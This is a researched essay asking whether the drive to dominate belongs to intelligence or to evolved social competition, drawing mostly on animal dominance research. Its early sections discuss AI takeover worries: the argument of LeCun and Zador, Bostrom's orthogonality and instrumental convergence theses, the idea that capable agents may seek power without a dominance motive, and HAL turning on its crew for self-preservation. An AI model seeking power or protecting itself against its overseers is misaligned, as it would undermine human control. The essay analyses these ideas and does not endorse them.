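# Is the wish to dominate a feature of intelligence or a human trait?

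## What does it mean to say that intelligent minds want to dominate?

In the study of animal behaviour, dominance is a relationship between two individuals in which one regularly gives way to the other. In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely to mean the top position in any contest, or the wish to hold it. Some people think this wish is part of intelligence, so any mind clever enough to rule over others would want to. Others think it is a human trait, inherited from quarrelsome primate ancestors. The question belongs mostly to biology and psychology, but it has drawn wider attention because the two views lead to opposite expectations about very intelligent machines.

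### An argument against the link

Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on *Scientific American*'s blog network in September 2019. LeCun was a computer scientist at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Zador was a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They asked why a machine would try to take over the world, as machines do in films, and concluded that it wouldn't.

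1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and to apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
2. In living things, natural selection supplied the goals. It built survival and reproduction as instincts into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms.
3. Our ancestors were primates, and often violent ones. Among them intelligence was a key to social dominance and helped its owners to reproduce.
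4. Because the two went together in our own history, we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.
5. AI systems never went through natural selection. They have no survival instinct, and so no impulse to dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which are useful in a struggle but do not create the drive to win it. They also cite observations on orangutans, elephants and testosterone, but their argument depends mostly on the reasoning above. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that people who fear power-hungry machines are projecting their own psychology onto them. LeCun has not changed his view. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he called it a fallacy that a system wants control because it is intelligent. Forlini (2026) reports his present position under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has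 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

The part of the argument about primates explains why people might believe that intelligence and dominance are linked, but it does not show that the belief is false. Evolution may well have disposed people to fear snakes, for example, and some snakes are venomous. The fact that intelligence leaves goals open also does not show that a machine's goals will be harmless. LeCun and Zador infer this from the fact that machines did not evolve by natural selection. The inference holds only if natural selection is the only way a wish to dominate can arise, and they give no argument for that.

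In the science-fiction plot that LeCun and Zador argue against, a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include gaining dominion over humanity. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew to preserve itself. Such a machine wants to go on existing and seeks dominion only as a means to that. LeCun and Zador reply that it would have no survival instinct. They may be right, but that leaves open whether a machine could have reason to protect itself without such an instinct.

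To get further one has to be stricter about the words.

### Intelligence and goals

The definition of intelligence that LeCun and Zador use is fairly standard. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered many others in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007); *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) puts the number at more than 70. Legg and Hutter's own definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without specifying which goals. A few definitions in the collection are narrower, such as "the mental ability to sustain successful life", which ties intelligence to one particular purpose. Someone who starts from that definition will find it harder to picture intelligence without a concern for survival, but that difficulty comes from the definition, not from the nature of minds. Here, intelligence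 means the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to reach goals, whatever they are.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people, but a miser wants it for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used this distinction to state two theses. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This is a more careful version of the claim that intelligence supplies only means. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, because certain things are useful for nearly everything.

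Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looks for weaknesses in this framework from four directions, one of which is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist, and a sufficiently intelligent mind would both discover them and be moved by them, then intelligence would have some influence on final goals after all. But such a discovery seems more likely to discourage a wish to rule over others than to produce one.

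### Dominance, rank and power

The scientific study of dominance began with hens. Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian zoologist, was ten when he started recording which of his chickens pecked which, and he published the result, the original "pecking order", in 1922. The top hen could peck all the others, and the bottom hen was pecked by all of them. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reviews the century of research that followed, including a long dispute over whether dominance is a property of an animal or of a relationship. For a time, researchers also measured dominance by access to food or mates, until they found that these often had little to do with who was aggressive to whom.

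Most of the field has since settled on a definition that Carlos Drews proposed in 1993, which describes dominance as "an attribute of the pattern of repeated, agonistic interactions between two individuals". Since the attribute belongs to a pattern between two animals, one animal alone cannot have it. The interactions must also be repeated, so winning a single fight is not enough. *DomArchive*, a paper that collects a hundred years of published dominance data, explains that ethologists use "agonistic" for aggressive and submissive behaviour taken together, so retreating counts as much as attacking.

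Drews then requires "a consistent outcome in favour of the same dyad member", a dyad being a pair. Consistency comes in degrees, and Strauss and colleagues contrast an animal that wins 51% of its encounters with one that wins them all. Finally, there must be "a default yielding response of its opponent rather than escalation". Two animals that fight hard every time they meet do not have a dominance relationship until the loser starts to yield, even if the same one usually wins. The relationship therefore depends on the subordinate's behaviour at least as much as the winner's.

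A dominance hierarchy is the set of all dominance relationships in a group. It is often nearly linear, meaning that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A usually dominates C. Schjelderup-Ebbe found exceptions among his hens, in the form of triangles where A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. An animal's rank is its position in the hierarchy. Rank is a useful summary, but it depends on who else is in the group, so the same hen may rank high in one yard and low in another.

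Drews's definition does not mention what either animal wants. Schjelderup-Ebbe had been less cautious and wrote that a hen's face radiated the joy of "satisfied pecking-lust". Hens could have a pecking order without feeling any such joy, so wanting to dominate needs a separate term. A dominance motive is an individual's disposition to seek rank or control over others as a final goal, for its own sake. Other writers call it an instinct, a drive, an impulse or a wish.

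A dominance relationship and the motive to dominate can each occur without the other. Other animals may give way to a very large animal that never sought a contest, and a man who longs to give orders may lose every struggle for office. The two are confused partly because disciplines define dominance differently. *Assertive, trainable and older dogs are perceived as more dominant*, a study of households with several dogs, notes that ethologists treat dominance as a relation between two animals, whereas psychologists have traditionally treated it as a personality trait.

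People easily mistake prestige and power for dominance. Prestige is rank that others grant freely because of skill, knowledge or generosity, without force or threat. A surgeon whose colleagues copy her technique has prestige. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Control over other people is one source of power, but so are money, tools and knowledge, so a hermit with a good workshop has some power even without subordinates. Leverage, which Strauss and colleagues mention, is an intermediate case. It is the hold that an individual has over others when it controls something they need and cannot take by force.

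### Three meanings of "dominant"

In the 2024 interview LeCun told TIME that orangutans have no drive to dominate, since it would be useless to them. "That's why humans are the dominant species, not orangutans," the interviewer replied. The reply doesn't contradict LeCun, because the two were talking about different things. LeCun meant a wish to rule, while the interviewer meant the supremacy of one species, whose activities determine what happens to others. Ethologists use a third meaning, rank within a group.

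LeCun and Zador move between all three in their article. They begin with the fear that machines will replace us as the dominant form of "life" on earth (supremacy), explain that fear by the role of intelligence in social dominance among primates (rank), and conclude that machines will lack the drive to dominate (a wish).

The grey squirrel shows why it helps to distinguish between displacing another species, having ranks within a group and wishing to rule. People brought it from North America to Britain in the nineteenth century, and it has since replaced the native red squirrel across most of England and Wales. It competes better for food in broadleaved woods, and it carries a virus that does it little harm but kills reds. Grey squirrels have ranks among themselves, and some give way to others at a source of food, but these ranks are not why they replaced the reds. Nobody supposes that grey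 squirrels wish to govern red squirrels. They are looking for food, and the reds are harmed just as much as if the greys did wish to govern them.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) surveys research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. It concludes from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence that when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. This kind of supremacy requires conflicting goals and a difference in ability, but neither agent has to want to rule.

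This limits what LeCun can prove with one of his favourite observations, that the cleverest people are seldom in charge. In a post reported by The Decoder, he adds that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that humans will remain the "apex species" even when machines surpass them. The remark about companies, if true, is evidence against a tight link between intelligence and rank among humans, and perhaps against one between intelligence and the wish for rank. It has little bearing on relations between humans and something much more intelligent. Orangutans, for example, came to depend on human decisions, but not because humans competed with them for rank.

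### Four theses

With the terms fixed, the dispute comes down to four claims:

- The universal thesis: any sufficiently intelligent mind will have a dominance motive because it is intelligent.
- The human-only thesis: the dominance motive is peculiar to humans.
- The evolved-trait thesis: dominance motives arise where natural selection under social competition rewards them, at any level of intelligence.
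- The instrumental thesis: capable agents with many different final goals have reason to gain power, with or without a dominance motive.

Yann LeCun, who opposes the universal thesis, gives one of its plainest wordings in another interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He says that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, believes a more intelligent entity "is going to want to take over the world". This is LeCun's summary, not a quotation, and Hinton might well put it differently. A single sufficiently intelligent mind without any wish for rank would refute the thesis, but unless "sufficiently" has a fixed threshold, a defender can always answer that the mind in question was not intelligent enough. One then has to look for indirect signs, such as whether the motive grows stronger with intelligence among people or across species. The thesis also holds that minds want to dominate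 because they are intelligent. Even if every intelligent mind known to us loved power, the cause might be their common ancestry.

A single non-human animal with a dominance motive would refute the thesis that only humans have one. The evidence would have to show that the animal will seek rank, or make sacrifices for it, beyond what rank brings in food, mates and safety. A pecking order is not enough, because it consists of relationships, not motives. Strauss and colleagues report that nearly all animal societies have some kind of dominance hierarchy, but someone could accept this and still maintain that only humans want rank for its own sake.

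LeCun's considered view is the evolved-trait thesis, though he is sometimes taken to defend the human-only thesis. He told TIME that the desire to dominate is "a consequence of human nature", which encourages that reading. But in the same answer he linked the desire to social, hierarchically organised species, and his article with Zador mentions male elephants that fight for dominance.

The thesis that selection through social competition produces dominance motives would be in difficulty if the motive turned out to follow intelligence instead of social competition, for instance if clever solitary animals had it and dull competitive ones did not. It would also be weakened if high rank had long been an advantage in some lineage and no motive to seek it had appeared, although a defender could reply that size or luck had settled the contests there. The thesis allows dominance motives to have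 other origins too, but LeCun and Zador's conclusion about machines depends on the stronger claim that only such selection produces them. A dominance motive in a mind that no such selection had shaped would refute the stronger claim but not the original thesis.

Different evidence is relevant to the instrumental thesis. Evidence that more power is of little use for most final goals would count against it, as would evidence that the effort and danger of acquiring power usually outweigh the benefit. So would a record of capable agents with varied goals who regularly left power alone when it was useful and both easy and safe to get. Finding that an agent has no dominance motive would not count against the thesis. The thesis is also about reasons, and an agent may have a reason to gain power but a stronger reason not to, as do most people who could profit from a crime.

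The evolved-trait and instrumental theses can both be true, because the first is about where one particular final goal comes from and the second is about what is useful to agents whatever their final goals. Suppose that two people want to run a ministry of health. One enjoys being obeyed, a taste inherited from ancestors who benefited from high rank. The other wants to eradicate malaria and needs the ministry's budget to do it. Both may campaign equally hard, and losing to the second is no better for a rival than losing to the first.

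Both theses start from the usefulness of rank. Rank can bring an animal food and mates, so selection could favour animals that sought it. Because rank helped them reproduce, animals came to want it for its own sake. An agent that can plan might also see that rank is useful and seek it, without ever coming to want it that way.

Asking whether the wish to dominate is a feature of intelligence or a human trait offers a choice between the universal thesis and the human-only thesis. Both are false if some animal of modest intelligence has the motive and some highly intelligent mind lacks it, as we would expect if the motive depends on a history of social competition. Whichever thesis is true, an agent without the motive might still have reason to seek power.

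## Which animals form dominance hierarchies, and why do hierarchies evolve?

After studying hens, Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe went on to watch more than fifty kinds of bird, and concluded that despotism was "the basic idea of the world", inseparable from all life. He even counted lightning as a despot over rock. He also made a narrower claim that is easier to check. Whenever two birds of one species live together, he wrote in a 1935 passage quoted by Strauss and colleagues, both know which of them has precedence. If anything like this holds across the animal kingdom, hierarchies can hardly depend on intelligence, and they are not unique to humans.

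In an early check at the University of Chicago, Masure and Allee repeated his observations on Brown Leghorn chickens and then on pigeons (*The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*, 1934). They watched thirteen young hens for 60 days and found a straight line from top to bottom, apart from one triangle low in the order, with no reversals. The order among eleven cockerels was less tidy. It had six triangles, and after 70 days two pairs had still not settled who could peck whom. When the second-ranking cockerel was pecked in the eye during a fight, the researchers removed him for two weeks. He came back fully healed, but even the bottom-ranking bird pecked him, and they had never before seen that bird peck another cockerel.

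The pigeons fitted Schjelderup-Ebbe's account less well, although he had reported a strict pecking order in pigeons too. A pigeon that was fleeing from another at the start of an hour might be chasing it by the end. Masure and Allee introduced the term "peck-dominance" for pairs like this, in which both birds sometimes retreat but one retreats less often. In 11 of the 21 possible pairs among seven females, the birds changed places at least once. One female spent the first 26 days at the bottom and later rose to the top, where she won 329 encounters and lost 58 in four weeks. The birds had a loose order, but "despot" is the wrong word for an animal that loses one encounter in seven, and some of the closer pairs would barely meet Drews's definition, which requires the loser to yield by default.

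### What a century of data shows

*DomArchive* gives an idea of how much data biologists have gathered since, with 436 data sets from 190 studies, covering 135 species and more than 243,000 interactions, in groups of about 14 animals on average. This shows that hierarchies are widespread but not that they are universal. The compilers looked for papers that used phrases such as "linear dominance" and "social hierarchy", or standard methods for measuring hierarchies, and a biologist whose animals had no hierarchy would have had little reason to use either. Some of the data are biased in the other direction. In one study of 31 flocks of willow tits, over 90% had linear hierarchies, but the researchers published the tables for the exceptions because those interested them.

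A better test is whether the hierarchies are more orderly than chance would make them. Suppose a coin toss settled every contest. Any three animals that had all met each other would still form a consistent ranking three times out of four, because only two of the eight possible sets of results are circular. Researchers therefore have to find more transitive triads, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, than chance would produce.

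McDonald and Shizuka (2012) made this comparison for 40 sets of data, on animals from ants to elephants, and found an excess of transitive triads in every one. In *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies*, Shizuka and McDonald (2015) extended the comparison to 172 groups from 113 studies. For each group, they kept the record of who had met whom but assigned the winners at random, a thousand times. Transitive triads were more common than in the random versions in 97% of the groups, and circular triads were rarer in 99%. The one clear exception was a captive group of female gorillas. Insects, fish, birds and primates did not differ systematically, which surprised Shizuka and McDonald, given how much these animals differ in ecology and cognitive capacity.

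Some of this order can arise without any animal knowing its place in it. If A beats B and then C, the three will form a ranking whatever happens when B and C meet. If A beats B and B beats C, however, C could still beat A and complete a circle. Shizuka and McDonald looked at the 138 groups in which observers had never seen some of the pairs interact. The first pattern, in which one animal has beaten two others, was more common than chance in 80% of these groups, and the second, the chain, was rarer than chance in 89%. The first pattern was even more common where the top animal took part in more contests. One vigorous animal that takes on all the others can therefore produce much of the order in its group.

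These figures don't measure how harsh the hierarchies are. Shizuka and McDonald counted an animal as dominant over another if it won more than half of their contests, so a flock of quarrelsome pigeons could score as orderly as a flock of hens. To compare harshness, biologists measure a hierarchy's steepness, meaning how sharply an animal's tendency to win rises with its rank. In *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026) calculated steepness for 156 tables of wins and losses from 38 primate species. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.84 for females and 0.81 for males, and very few groups fell below 0.5. But hierarchies looked steeper when observers had recorded more interactions, and less linear when more pairs had no recorded interactions. Claims that one species is more despotic than another are therefore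 less certain than the claim that both have some kind of order.

Schjelderup-Ebbe was roughly right about the groups in which people have looked for dominance. Even his remark about pairs of birds was fairly accurate, since ties made up only about 2% of pairs in Shizuka and McDonald's data, although many other pairs may have had no relationship at all. But his claim about "all life" goes far beyond this, because animals that spend most of their lives alone have no group in which to form a hierarchy. Rubenstein and Rubenstein (2024) point out in *Social Behavior* that all animals must come together at some point to breed, but few are highly social.

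### Wasps, crayfish and sea anemones

The most informative cases here are animals with very small brains, such as the European paper wasp. In spring, the females emerge from hibernation and start new nests, sometimes alone and sometimes in a group. According to *Novel Insights into the Ontogeny of Nestmate Recognition in Polistes Social Wasps*, females that start a nest together form a linear hierarchy. The top female stays on the nest and lays most of the eggs, while the others do the work and largely give up breeding. Some paper wasps also have facial markings that indicate their status.

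Bumblebee workers also form hierarchies. *The Neuropeptide Neuroparsin-A Regulates the Establishment of Dominance Hierarchy in Bumblebees* reports on queenless groups of three workers, chosen to be similar in size so that size could not determine rank. One bee in each group soon did most of the threatening, by pumping her abdomen or buzzing her wings at the others. By the seventh day, the dominant bee won 88% of her encounters. A bee's brain has roughly a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human's.

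Crayfish fight with increasing severity until they have a hierarchy, after which the fights become fewer and milder. According to *Crustacean Hyperglycemic Hormone (cHH) as a Modulator of Aggression in Crustacean Decapods*, the dominant animal holds its body high, starts most of the attacks and gets first access to scarce resources, while the subordinate crouches and escapes. Small differences in size can decide which animal becomes dominant. Momohara, Kanai and Nagayama (2013), in *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters*, paired males that differed in size by only 3–7%, and the larger one won over 80% of the time, although earlier wins and losses could overturn this advantage.

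Sea anemones have no brain, only a loose net of nerve cells, yet many fight their neighbours over space on the rock. *A RNA-seq approach to identify putative toxins from acrorhagi* describes their weapons, the acrorhagi, which are small sacs full of stinging cells at the base of the tentacles. During a fight the anemone inflates them and presses them against its opponent, where they leave a strip of stinging tissue surrounded by dead flesh. This is aggression, but calling it a hierarchy would require evidence that one anemone comes to yield to another by default. Anemones show that animals can have damaging fights with their own species without a brain, and the wasps, bees and crayfish show that a small brain is enough for ranks.

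Because wasps have hierarchies, human hierarchies are not evidence that ranking comes from human nature in particular, or from intelligence. Wasp hierarchies therefore remove one common reason for believing the human-only thesis and one for believing the universal thesis. They do not refute the human-only thesis, which is about a motive.

### Why fighting and yielding both pay

Animals have an obvious reason to fight for food or mates, but it is less clear why an opponent would give way, and keep giving way for months. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith, working with George Price and others, used game-theory models to explain how natural selection could produce both behaviours. The simplest of these models is the Hawk-Dove game.

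Two animals of the same species meet over a prize, such as a piece of food. The prize is worth V = 4 and a serious injury costs C = 10, both measured in offspring gained or lost. "Hawk" and "Dove" are names for two inherited ways of behaving. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a show of threat but retreats as soon as the other attacks. The average results are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
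|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gets | −3 | 4 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | 2 |

When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, for an average of (4 − 10)/2 = −3. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. When two Doves meet, each has an even chance of getting 4 or nothing, and neither is injured, so each averages 2.

A population of Doves would do well, at 2 each, but it would not last. A single Hawk born among them would win 4 every time, and its descendants would spread. A population of Hawks would not last either, because each would average −3 and a Dove among them would do better by getting nothing. To find where the mixture settles, let p be the share of Hawks:

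- A Hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p.
- A Dove averages 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p.

The two average payoffs are equal when p = 0.4. If Hawks rose to 50% of the population, they would average 0.5 and Doves 1, so the share of Hawks would fall. If Hawks fell to 30%, they would average 1.9 and Doves 1.4, so their share would rise. In general, the stable share of Hawks is V/C, as long as the harm from injury (C) is greater than the value of the prize (V).

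When 40% of the animals are Hawks, Hawks and Doves both average 1.2, compared with the 2 that each would get if all were Doves. Injuries account for the difference of 0.8. Two Hawks meet in 16% of contests, and injuries in each of those contests reduce the pair's combined payoff by 10, or an average of 5 per animal. Natural selection does not remove this loss, because a Hawk among Doves benefits even though its success makes the population worse off.

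A convention can remove it. Suppose an animal fights if it reached the food first and retreats if it came second. Two such animals never fight each other. Each arrives first half of the time, so it gets 4 in half of its contests and 0 in the rest, which brings the average back to 2. Unlike the population of Doves, this one is stable, because an animal that came second and fought anyway would average −3 instead of 0, and one that came first and behaved like a Dove would average 2 instead of 4. The rule need not depend on strength, and in theory the opposite rule, that the latecomer keeps the food, would work equally well. Canaries follow something like a convention of place. A male that ranks lowest at the shared baths and food dishes will still dominate the others close to his own nest.

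Which animal arrived first changes from one meeting to the next, so a rule based on arrival does not create ranks. But if the cue is a trait of the animal, such as its size, its age or its memory of how the last fight ended, the same animal gives way every time, and the pair has a dominance relationship. The average is still 2, but now the dominant gets 4 at every meeting and the subordinate gets nothing. The subordinate would do better in a mixture of Hawks and Doves with no such rule, where she would average 1.2. She yields because her opponent will fight, and she would lose 3 on average if she fought back. Peace is a by-product of each animal doing the best it can against the others, so hierarchies do not exist for the good of the group, and subordinates do not yield because the arrangement suits them.

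Unequal strength makes the rule less arbitrary. If the larger animal wins 80% of fights, as it did among the crayfish, and the prize is again worth 4 and an injury again subtracts 10, the larger animal averages 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 per fight and the smaller one 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.2. The larger animal gains by fighting even an opponent that never backs down, so a convention under which the stronger yields could not last. With the same prize and injury values, this is true whenever the stronger animal wins more than about 71% of fights.

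When two animals are closely matched, the cue is less reliable and a fight is more likely. Vulturine guineafowl roughly fit this pattern. Strauss and colleagues report that these birds direct their most demanding forms of aggression at others of similar rank and use less demanding forms against birds further down. Not all species are so selective. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018) compares 172 groups from 85 species and finds three main patterns. In one, animals attack all lower-ranked group members equally.

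The Hawk-Dove game is crude. Real animals size each other up, escalate gradually and differ in how hungry they are, and the values of 4 and 10 are only illustrations. But the basic logic also holds in more realistic models, and it doesn't require animals to reason. Each "strategy" can be an inherited reflex, as long as animals with the better reflex leave more offspring, so biologists can apply the same kind of theory to animals without brains. *Analysis of direct and indirect genetic effects in fighting sea anemones*, for instance, starts from the classic contest models' implication that how an animal fights depends on its opponent's genes as well as its own.

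### The conditions that favour a hierarchy

If this account is right, hierarchies should appear where one animal can keep something worth competing for from the others. Masure and Allee saw relatively little pecking unless there was food around, and crowded cockerels mostly left each other alone on the roost. Among vervet monkeys in Kenya, high-ranking females feed better when food grows in clumps, but not when it is spread out and the others can eat elsewhere. Rank is also worth less to a top male when all the females in his group are fertile at once, because he cannot guard them all.

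Remembering past contests is useful only if the same animals meet again. In a shoal of many thousands of herring, two fish that have fought may never meet again. But the group doesn't have to be closed. Wild ravens feed in groups whose membership keeps changing, yet *Dominance in a socially dynamic setting* reports that two such groups scored 0.82 and 0.96 for transitivity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect order. This may be possible because ravens can keep track of many individuals. Animals that display their status, like the wasps with marked faces, can manage with less memory.

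Differences in strength help settle which animal yields, but other factors must also contribute to hierarchies. Shizuka and McDonald cite an early theoretical result that strength alone would produce a linear hierarchy only under very strict conditions, for example if the slightest difference always decided the winner. In all but the smallest groups, some animals will be almost equal in strength. The size-matched bumblebees also ended up with clear ranks. The leading candidates for the other factors are the effects of having won or lost before and of having watched others win or lose.

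Finally, it matters how much a subordinate would lose by leaving. In the game above the subordinate gets nothing, which a real animal would not accept if it could do better elsewhere. If she could expect 1 on her own, a dominant that benefits from her company would have to let her have at least that much. In Sandra Vehrencamp's 1983 models of animal societies, the share of breeding that dominants can take depends on what subordinates could get by leaving. Hens in a pen cannot leave, and young red foxes often stay on as subordinates because they may well die if they leave and have little chance of a high rank in another group.

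Primatologists turned these conditions into a general theory of female societies. In 1980 Richard Wrangham argued that females in some species stay with their relatives and form alliances because of how food is distributed. Sterck, Watts and van Schaik set out a fuller version in 1997. Females gain by contesting food when it comes in rich patches that a few animals can hold, such as a fruiting tree. They stay near relatives who will support them, and steep hierarchies develop. When food is scattered, or the patches are too small or too large to be worth defending, contests bring little benefit, and hierarchies should be weak or absent.

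Squirrel monkeys provide one of the best tests, because closely related species live in different conditions. In Peru, where the monkeys often contest fruit trees, females stay with their kin and have a clear hierarchy. In Costa Rica, where the monkeys feed mostly in small, dispersed patches and hardly ever quarrel over food, females have no detectable hierarchy and tend to leave the group they were born in. This is what the theory predicts, although two species are a small sample.

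The theory does less well across a wider range of animals. De Silva (2016), in work on Asian elephants, notes that linear hierarchies seem common whatever the animals eat. She also points out that the scarce resource is not always food. Water can matter more to hoofed mammals, whereas many primates seldom need to drink, so a theory designed for monkeys may not apply to antelope. She thinks biologists still understand egalitarian animal societies particularly poorly, despite decades of effort.

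Ancestry may be part of the explanation. Female rhesus macaques enforce strict submission and rarely reconcile after a conflict, while female Tonkean macaques often hit back and often reconcile. Spicher and colleagues found that female hierarchies tended to be similarly steep in closely related primates, as expected if such habits pass down a lineage and change slowly. But a second statistical test gave a weaker result, and they found no such pattern in males. They also found no difference between wild and captive groups after allowing for group size, and Shizuka and McDonald found none in their wider sample. This is a problem for a theory that relies heavily on natural food supplies. A defender could reply that captivity preserves the conditions that matter, because keepers tend to put food in one place and the animals can't leave. This may be true, but the theory becomes hard to test if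 almost any setting can count as favourable to hierarchy.

### Groups without a clear hierarchy

Some animals live in groups without any obvious ranking. Large shoals of fish and migrating herds are the least surprising examples, since their members are mostly strangers to each other. Costa Rican squirrel monkeys are more surprising, because they live in stable troops and presumably know one another. So are northern muriquis, Brazilian monkeys whose males spend much of their time peacefully side by side and seldom fight over females.

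Whether some insects form dominance hierarchies depends on the definition of dominance. *Shared genes related to aggression, rather than chemical communication* explains that physical aggression determines who breeds in some species, while chemical signals do in others. A honeybee queen lays nearly all the eggs in a colony of tens of thousands without having to fight her workers. She is extremely dominant if dominance means unequal breeding, but she hardly has a dominance relationship with her workers under Drews's definition, which requires repeated contests and yielding.

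The best-known large mammal without an apparent dominance hierarchy is the female African lion. Craig Packer, Anne Pusey and Lynn Eberly reported in 2001 that the females of a pride show no sign of one and breed at similar rates. Lionesses are dangerous and fairly evenly matched, so even the winner of a serious fight could be badly hurt. They give birth in hiding, where other females can't easily interfere, and they need each other to defend their cubs and territory. A lioness could therefore monopolise little of what matters to her, and would risk a lot by trying. Lionesses do, however, attack and sometimes kill females from neighbouring prides.

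## Do animals want rank, or do some just keep winning?

A hen that drives others off the grain every morning will rank at the top of the pecking order, whether she cares about her rank or only about the grain. Evidence for a dominance motive therefore has to come from something other than rank itself, such as experiments on the brain or situations in which rank brings no food or mates. Winning and losing can also produce many effects on their own, so the evidence has to show something beyond those effects.

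### Ranks without a motive

In many species, an animal that has won a fight is more likely to win its next one, and an animal that has lost is more likely to lose again. *Game theory in biology* reserves the terms "winner effect" and "loser effect" for contests against new opponents, because a previous opponent may remember the last result. The effects are common but not universal, and some species have only one. A male copperhead snake that has lost tends to lose again, even to a smaller rival, but winning does not improve its later chances. According to *Female Dominance over Males in Primates*, a fight may change an animal's fighting ability, through its hormones, or only its perception of that ability. Either change could happen without the animal caring about rank.

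van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, studied this process with a computer model, DomWorld. Each simulated animal has a score for its fighting power, and its chance of winning is its own score divided by the sum of both scores. After a fight, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls by the same amount, which is a fixed step multiplied by the chance that the winner had of losing. An expected win therefore changes little, and an upset changes a lot.

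Suppose that two hens, A and B, both start with a score of 16, and that the step is 9, the value van Haeringen and Hemelrijk used for hens. If A happens to win the first three fights, the scores change like this:

| Before fight | A's score | B's score | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 2 | 20.5 | 11.5 | 64% |
| 3 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 74% |
| 4 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 81% |

The hens had even chances in the first fight, but by the fourth A is a strong favourite. Whichever hen wins the first fight will also win the next two about 47% of the time (0.64 × 0.74), compared with 25% if past results made no difference. An early lead is easily lost: if B had won the second fight, she would have gained 5.8 points and become the slight favourite, at 54%. But one hen is likely to pull ahead eventually, even though the two were equally strong and neither was seeking rank. In this version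 of the model, each animal simply attacks any other that comes too close.

To check how lifelike the results are, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk compared 14 simulated groups of four animals with 14 real groups of four hens. Both sets of groups were about 98% linear, but the researchers had chosen the step of 9 to produce this match, so it isn't evidence for the model. Other similarities are more informative. Repeated attacks on the same victim made up 52% of the simulated fights and 49% of the hens' attacks, and success fell about equally steeply with rank in both.

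The model also differed from the real hens in several ways. The longest series of attacks on one victim was 17 in the simulations and about 120 among the hens. Half of the hens' reversals, in which the previous loser attacked the previous winner, came within the first 60 interactions, compared with 9% in the model. The hens also tended to retaliate immediately after a reversal, unlike the simulated animals. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that some of this was due to the cage, because the hens could not get away from an attacker, whereas the simulated animals had unlimited space. This is plausible, and observing hens in a larger space would test it.

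Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, are more sceptical about winner and loser effects, partly because of experiments on cichlid fish. Fish that had lost before lost again 87% of the time in isolated pairs, but only 59% of the time in groups of four, which was not significantly different from chance. Lasting differences between the fish did not reliably determine rank in groups either. Researchers separated the fish for two weeks, long enough for them to forget each other, and then reunited them. The same fish dominated in 94% of isolated pairs, but 73% of the groups of four formed a different hierarchy.

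So pairwise experience does not fully explain what happens in groups, but the missing factor need not be a wish for rank. Chase and Lindquist had earlier proposed that hens are aware of the hierarchy and try to keep it linear. A hen at the bottom could help by accepting her place, which an animal that wanted to rise would be unlikely to do.

### What happens in a winning mouse

The most direct experiments send two mice into opposite ends of a tube too narrow for them to pass each other, so one has to back out. Fei Wang, Hailan Hu and colleagues used this test in *Bidirectional Control of Social Hierarchy by Synaptic Efficacy in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (2011) to rank mice that shared a cage. Winners also tended to get more food, mark more territory and sing more courtship songs to females, according to the Institute of Neuroscience, Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *Climbing up the social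 ladder* (2011). Some trimmed their cage-mates' whiskers. The ranks were only moderately stable. *Eliminating the VGlut2-Dependent Glutamatergic Transmission of Parvalbumin-Expressing Neurons* notes that mice in the 2011 experiment kept the same position from one day to the next in 59% of cases, compared with 87% in its own experiment.

Wang and colleagues found that neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, received stronger excitatory signals in high-ranking mice than in their subordinates. To test whether these signals caused high rank or resulted from it, the researchers altered them. They gave low-ranking mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that passes signals between neurons, and these mice rose in rank. High-ranking mice given a fragment that interferes with the same receptor fell in rank. The signals were therefore a cause of rank,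 but they could have worked in several ways. Yong (2011) explained in *One gene turns low-ranking mice into alpha-rodents* that the promoted mice might have become more aggressive or merely less fearful.

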